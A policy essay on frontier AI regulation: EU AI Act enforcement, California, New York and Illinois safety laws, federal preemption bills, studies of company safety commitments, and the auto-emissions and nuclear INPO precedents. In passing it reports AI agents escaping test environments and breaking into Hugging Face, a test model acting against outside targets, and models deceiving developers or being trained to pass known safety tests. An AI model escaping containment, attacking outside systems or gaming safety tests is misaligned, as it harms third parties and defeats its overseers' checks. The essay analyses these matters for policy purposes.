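The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Commission's first requests for information, sent in two sets in late August. In one set, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the AI Office opened channels for complaints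 and whistleblowers, which could bring in information that companies leave out of their answers.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about their models' escapes from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office therefore asked how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and which incidents happened in Europe. Virkkunen thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, better monitoring would help more than stricter reporting deadlines.

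It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt it does, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so if the Commission loses the argument, companies could have no duty under the Act to report some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

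Hardwareluxx reported in October that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty. Virkkunen said in November that a formal investigation was possible. The code's drafters had complained in 2025 that no one at the AI Office was responsible for monitoring frontier AI. The office has since begun to track the technology more systematically. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November the office presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

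### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically about the safety of frontier models, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states while no comprehensive federal law existed.

Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the law requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The law does not prescribe particular safety controls. The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate, so a review that changes nothing can satisfy the law.

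Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define the term. Anthropic called its 2025 change to the rule on insiders minor, although the change reduced protection, and a company could also call a similar change minor under SB 53. A company can also apply a looser rule first and explain it up to 30 days later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since the company promises in it to publish each new version before it takes effect.

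Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives a deadline of 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. The definition is narrow. A loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company's website that injures nobody may not qualify.

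By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must begin a yearly review of whether the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. New California laws usually take effect the following January, so a definition found outdated in early 2027 would probably remain in force until 2028. From 2027, the state's emergency office will publish anonymised yearly reports on critical incidents, which should give legislators better evidence for revisions.

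The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. Even if a court found one violation for each of the 80 incidents in the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI, the penalties would total at most $80 million, which is modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Developers may worry more about the publicity and any evidence that comes out in court.

### New York, Illinois and California's rules for auditors

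New York and Illinois have copied much of California's approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as sharing the same core template. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and give companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

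The RAISE Act adds something like a registration system. Large developers must identify themselves and the people responsible, and help pay for their own supervision, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). An agency with its own income can keep specialists who notice when a framework is out of date, provided the state hires them.

Illinois goes further and requires an independent audit every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the cut-off for large developers at $500 million of revenue in the previous year. According to Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary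 and redacted report must be published within 30 days. The companies that signed the accord agreed to hire auditors a year earlier than Illinois requires, but did not promise to publish the results.

California has since passed two laws about the auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, which Senator McNerney's office says must have suitable expertise and use credible methods. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires developers to review their controls, but both could help other states and the accord's signatories decide which auditors to trust.

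| Rules | Regular review | What else triggers action | What companies publish | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Framework every 12 months, main model reports every 6 | Incidents, new abilities or tools, weaker safeguards | Summaries where necessary, with full texts going to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | Framework every year | A new or substantially changed model | Framework, and material changes with reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
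| New York, RAISE Act | Framework every year | A new or substantially changed model | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework every year, with a yearly audit from 2028 | A new or substantially changed model | As in California, plus a summary and redacted version of the audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
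| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | None for developers | A developer asks for an assessment | No regular publication by developers | None for developers that stay out |

### Three ways to write the duty

Legislators can write a safety rule into the statute, tell an agency to write it, or require companies to follow their own rules. Most of these laws combine the methods.

How long a fixed rule in a statute stays useful depends on what it covers. A 15-day limit for reporting incidents or a ban on a harmful use, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, can stay useful for years because neither depends on how capable models are. A compute threshold becomes outdated much faster. Fixed rules are also the hardest for companies to weaken, although legislatures can weaken them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)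 reports that in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges to its 2024 AI law, Colorado replaced that law with one based mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

An agency can revise a technical standard without a vote in the legislature. Whether it does so depends on its staff, budget and political support. The EU code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and urged the Commission to recruit as Britain's AI Security Institute does, by paying well above normal government salaries and approaching candidates directly. An agency without expert staff may leave an old standard in place because nobody there can write a better one.

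A company with a duty to follow its own framework can tighten or loosen the rules within days, which is both a strength and a weakness. The same is true of the standards that companies write for themselves under the accord, but the state can enforce only the framework, in whichever version is current.

### Do companies set their own bar?

One objection to California's approach is that a company can promise very little and keep its promise. SB 53 specifies the subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risk and responds to incidents, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Illinois' audits do not solve this problem, because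 they also measure a company against its own framework.

Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI did the same when it stopped tracking persuasion. A legal duty to publish and justify changes would have allowed both decisions, so in these cases it would have protected the public no better than the companies' voluntary practice did.

Penalties can encourage companies to promise less. If breaking a promise in the framework can cost $1 million, a company's lawyers have a reason to keep ambitious promises out of it. OpenAI already puts practices that go beyond the law in a separate document, its Preparedness Framework.

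The objection is right about the level of protection, but enforceable promises are more valuable than it implies. Without SB 53, a company that published a framework and then ignored it would face mainly embarrassment, whereas under the law the attorney general can sue. The state also collects incident reports, which may later help it set a reasonable minimum.

European rules address more of the objection. Signatories to the EU code also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but their frameworks must be state of the art, and the AI Office can decide that a framework does not meet the Act's requirements. An American state could get much of the same benefit, while still letting companies write their own frameworks, by adding a few minimum standards to its existing law and allowing an agency to raise them.

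### Federal bills and the attempt to override state laws

Any state that wanted to add minimum standards would face uncertainty about federal law. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models or a general ban on state laws about them. The main dispute has been over *preemption*, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

Opponents of state regulation first tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat some state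 AI laws as overridden when they conflict with federal rules. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws in this way.

Political pressure has had a more immediate effect. Utah's HB 286 passed a committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

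In June 2026 a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives combined federal AI rules with a shorter, three-year ban on state AI laws. It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state legislators signed a letter against the ban. At a debate in December, Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

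Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so updating the rules on them would largely fall to Congress.

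On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different approach called *floor preemption*. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, so states could keep strengthening their rules as models improved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

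Technology companies would prefer a single standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argues that different definitions and duties in each state are especially expensive for small businesses. His argument is weaker when applied to frontier laws that put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the three state laws already share a template. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies more consistency without lowering the standard.

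A federal floor would still leave courts to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, while the federal law might require audits but allow 15 days for reports. A judge who compared the two laws as a whole could strike down the state's 72-hour deadline, while one who compared them clause by clause would keep it. The bill could settle this by specifying which comparison courts should make, but Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

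Trahan's approach has better prospects in the next Congress because Democrats won both chambers in November. But their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and Trump, who opposes new federal rules, could veto any bill that passes. The current Congress ends in early January, so unless it passes the bill before then, Trahan will have to introduce it again.

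## Whether voluntary commitments are kept

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so at the national level American companies are still mostly bound by their own promises. The oldest of these promises are more than three years old, long enough to check whether the companies kept them. Several groups of researchers have tried, mainly by reading what the companies publish.

### The commitments of July 2023

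The first White House commitments contained eight promises. Companies would test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyber attacks, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They would reward outsiders who found flaws, mark audio and images made by AI, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They would also research risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

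Several promises covered only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, so a company that never built one could keep those promises by doing nothing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the White House changed this wording in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. The new version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own "current most advanced model". This extended the promises to developers with less powerful models, but it is unclear whether "current" refers to a company's best model when it signed or its best model at any given time. Under the second reading, a cheaper, less powerful model released after a company's flagship would not be covered, even if it had dangerous cyber skills.

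In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues note that the revocation of President Biden's executive order did not undo them. The companies meant to keep the commitments until regulation replaced them, so they still seem to apply, although a company could argue that the European and Californian laws now cover many of the same issues. The White House never created a way to monitor the commitments, so a company could also stop following them without telling anyone.

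### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions about what each company had done. One was whether the company reports its models' limitations, and another was whether it has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. A company earned a point for a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

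The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic was second with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Signing two months earlier is unlikely to explain that gap. The researchers suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better, which would mean that some companies scored well for things they were already doing.

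Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. But eight of the 16 made no audio or image models, so they got most of these points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than for any other promise. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models.

Companies scored lowest on average for protecting model weights, and at least ten scored zero. The study gives this average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because it lists Palantir with both zero and full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

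A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and a company might protect its models well but say nothing publicly about it to avoid helping thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

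### Who published a safety framework

One of the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had one. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, raising the number of signatories from 16 to 20, according to MLex (2025).

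An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from shortly after the deadline, lists frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories, including a draft from xAI. Ten of the 11 were among the original 16 signatories, which had almost nine months to prepare. Of the other nine, seven had published no framework, IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

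Fewer companies count as having kept the promise if their frameworks must also contain everything they promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories had failed to meet at least one part of it. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, names Meta and xAI among them, although both had published something.

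Nvidia has since published a framework, which brings the latest count to 12 of 20. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) still found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai, so the count among the original 16 has apparently not changed since the deadline. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU code, under which companies send their frameworks to the AI Office.

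The deadline had some effect. Six of the 11 frameworks, from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, appeared around that time. After it passed, the remaining companies had little reason to hurry because missing it had no consequences for them.

### How good the frameworks are

A company can keep the promise by publishing a framework that contains very little. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, therefore scored the text of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. They gave firm promises higher scores than statements that a company "may consider" something.

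The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No framework described a convincing process for discovering kinds of danger that nobody had listed in advance. Seven of the 12 did not mention internal audits. However, a company that adopted the best of the 12 frameworks' provisions for each criterion would score 54%, so much of the weakness comes from what companies chose to leave out.

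The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index assesses companies' conduct more broadly. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protections. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, using evidence up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). Anthropic again came first, with a C+. The table shows these scores alongside those from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the two other studies.

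| Company | White House promises: Wang and colleagues | Framework text: Stelling and colleagues | Index, July 2025: Future of Life Institute | Index, July 2026: Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
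| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | – | – | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Most companies scored slightly higher in 2026 than a year earlier, but the institute had added indicators, so small changes mean little. xAI's fall is large enough to take seriously. The averages also hide important changes. Anthropic's score rose slightly even though it gave up its pledge to pause that year, which the institute criticised in the index. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

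The two assessments of frameworks partly overlap, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Each assessor also has a stake in the subject. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its study with 24%. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI, and its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

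### What companies say against the scores

Companies object that scores based on published documents miss much of what they do. After the institute's July 2025 index, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the Guardian that it did not account for all the company's safety work. The 2026 index has the same limitation, since only five of the nine companies answered its survey and the institute cannot verify the answers. The objection is fair, but companies decide what to publish. They could let an auditor check the confidential evidence and publish only the conclusion.

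Companies also read their promises differently from the people scoring them. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for reporting flaws, but the researchers found no statement that these covered its AI systems. Meta's reading is at least arguable, because the commitments never specified what would be enough. The accord of September 2026 has the same problem, because it doesn't define terms such as "independent".

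A company could keep every promise in its framework and still score 18%, because Stelling and colleagues measured the promises against standards that mature industries took decades to develop. The researchers acknowledge this. They also report the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, and the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its rivals use weaker safeguards. These are reasons to allow revisions, but they do not explain why so few frameworks provide for an internal audit, which would limit a company's flexibility only slightly.

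### Done, kept up, and effective

The studies tend to conflate three questions: whether a company did what it promised, whether it kept doing so as its models changed, and whether anyone was safer as a result. There is much less evidence on the second question than on the first, and much less again on the third.

There is fairly good evidence that companies often keep their promises, at least when these are specific and public. Anyone can see whether a framework exists or a report came out, but it is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. By their own accounts in the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic had put most of its policy into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still working on theirs. OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although Wang and colleagues had given it full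 marks for information sharing.

Evidence on whether companies maintain their commitments over time is patchier, because most studies describe a single moment. Comparing successive versions of a framework helps fill this gap. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, so readers can trace each change. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions from xAI and two from Google DeepMind, and found that both companies had made some commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

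The xAI draft also contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework a month later omitted the thresholds. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. A researcher who checked only whether xAI had a framework would have recorded the commitment as kept in both February and August.

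Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. Companies can therefore get worse at keeping a promise even after showing that they can.

None of these studies measured whether the commitments reduced risk. Stelling and colleagues say they are assuming that better frameworks lower risk. OpenAI's record shows why that assumption needs testing. OpenAI had the best score on the White House commitments, and the July 2026 index ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad set of tests. That same month, agents in one of its tests broke into Hugging Face. A customer who took the ranking as a measure of safety would have been misled. Still, one incident does not prove that the scores are worthless, since a company that tests more may also have more accidents in testing.

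To show that a promise reduced risk, researchers would have to show that it led the company to adopt a control it otherwise wouldn't have, and that the control prevented harm. There is some evidence that controls prevent harm. When UK AISI added one sentence to Astra's instructions, the model acted against outside targets in far fewer runs. It is harder to show that a promise led to a control, because companies have other reasons to be careful. OpenAI's framework required stronger protection for Astra in August 2026, and OpenAI provided it, but the company had just been through the Hugging Face incident and might have tightened its controls anyway.

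Older industries have a longer record of voluntary commitments. Two of their arrangements ran for at least ten years and produced figures that outsiders could compare with what was promised.

### The European car makers' promise

In July 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that the average new car its members sold in the EU would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was about a quarter less than the 1995 average of 185 grams. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009. The European Commission accepted the offer in place of a law but warned that it would consider legislation if the industry fell short.

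The car makers reached their interim target for 2003 early. Then improvement slowed, partly because people bought heavier and more powerful cars. In February 2007, with average emissions still around 160 grams, the Commission announced it would propose a law. The average for all new cars in the EU was about 154 grams in 2008, so emissions had fallen by roughly 17% instead of 25%.

The promise applied to the association as a whole and carried no penalty. A company that sold large cars at a good profit could leave the reductions to its competitors, and the association could not make it do more. The law of 2009 gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, so that the EU average would fall to 130 grams by 2015, and set fines for missing it. Under the original scale, a company that sold a million cars and missed its target by five grams would owe €235 million. The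 average reached about 127 grams in 2013, two years early, although high fuel prices and new car taxes also helped.

But part of this success appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars in 2001 emitted about 9% more on the road than in official tests, and that the gap had grown to about 42% by 2015. Manufacturers had become better at passing the test, much as an AI developer might train a model to do well on a known safety test without making it safer in use. Legal penalties made the target more important to the companies and so gave them more reason to exploit weaknesses in the test.

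The car makers' promise was still easier to check than most AI commitments. It set a number and a date, and the Commission regularly published progress figures, so nobody could seriously dispute that the industry was falling short. The danger of an AI model can't be measured in a comparable unit, but an AI commitment could at least specify acts that outsiders can count, such as having a model independently tested before its release.

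The comparison also understates the risk of delay. Europe took eleven years to replace the car makers' promise with a law, and the first binding targets came three years later. Each year's delay added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, but no single car could cause a disaster, whereas a dangerous AI model could do great harm within days. Developers would also release dozens of models in the time Europe took to replace the promise.

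### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that ran a commercial reactor in the United States joined.

INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other operators, to each plant about every two years. The team watches the work, interviews people and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It does not publish the grade, but it presents the results to the chief executives of all the operators, so a company with a badly run plant has to face its peers.

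A poor grade also costs an operator money, because the mutual company that insures the plants, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The company also requires its members to belong to INPO. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the operators as *Hostages of Each Other* in the title of his 1994 history of the institute. Federal liability law gives them a further reason to care about each other's plants, because every other operator must contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

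Pressure from other operating companies became much more effective at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed it. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe assessment of its management, and the company's chairman and president left within months.

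American reactors improved greatly in the first two decades of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Significant safety events fell from about 2.4 per reactor in 1985 to about 0.1 in 1997. The typical plant could deliver 63% of its maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Peer review also missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage in time.

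Unlike the car makers' association, INPO could judge each member separately, and a bad judgment had consequences. It also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. The accord's signatories have promised audits, but the accord sets no consequences for a bad one. The self-regulatory organisation under discussion for AI would have the same weakness unless companies gained something from membership and good results. Government agencies could provide part of the incentive by buying AI services only from companies with a satisfactory review, and insurers could charge the others more.

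AI companies would find INPO's openness among members harder to copy. In the 1980s, most American nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they lost little by showing other operators' engineers around their plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff, and an engineer who studied a rival's safeguards might also learn how it trains its models. Reviewers from outside the industry would avoid this problem but would know less about the work.

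Insurers would also struggle to set a fair price, because they have little experience of losses from frontier models and the next model may fail differently. Foreign developers and those that release open-weight models could stay outside the arrangement, whereas nobody could run a nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence.

A nuclear reactor changes slowly, so a peer review every two years can still describe the plant accurately. A frontier AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period. For peer review to work in AI, reviewers would have to return for each major release, and companies would have to give them enough time to finish before customers got the model.
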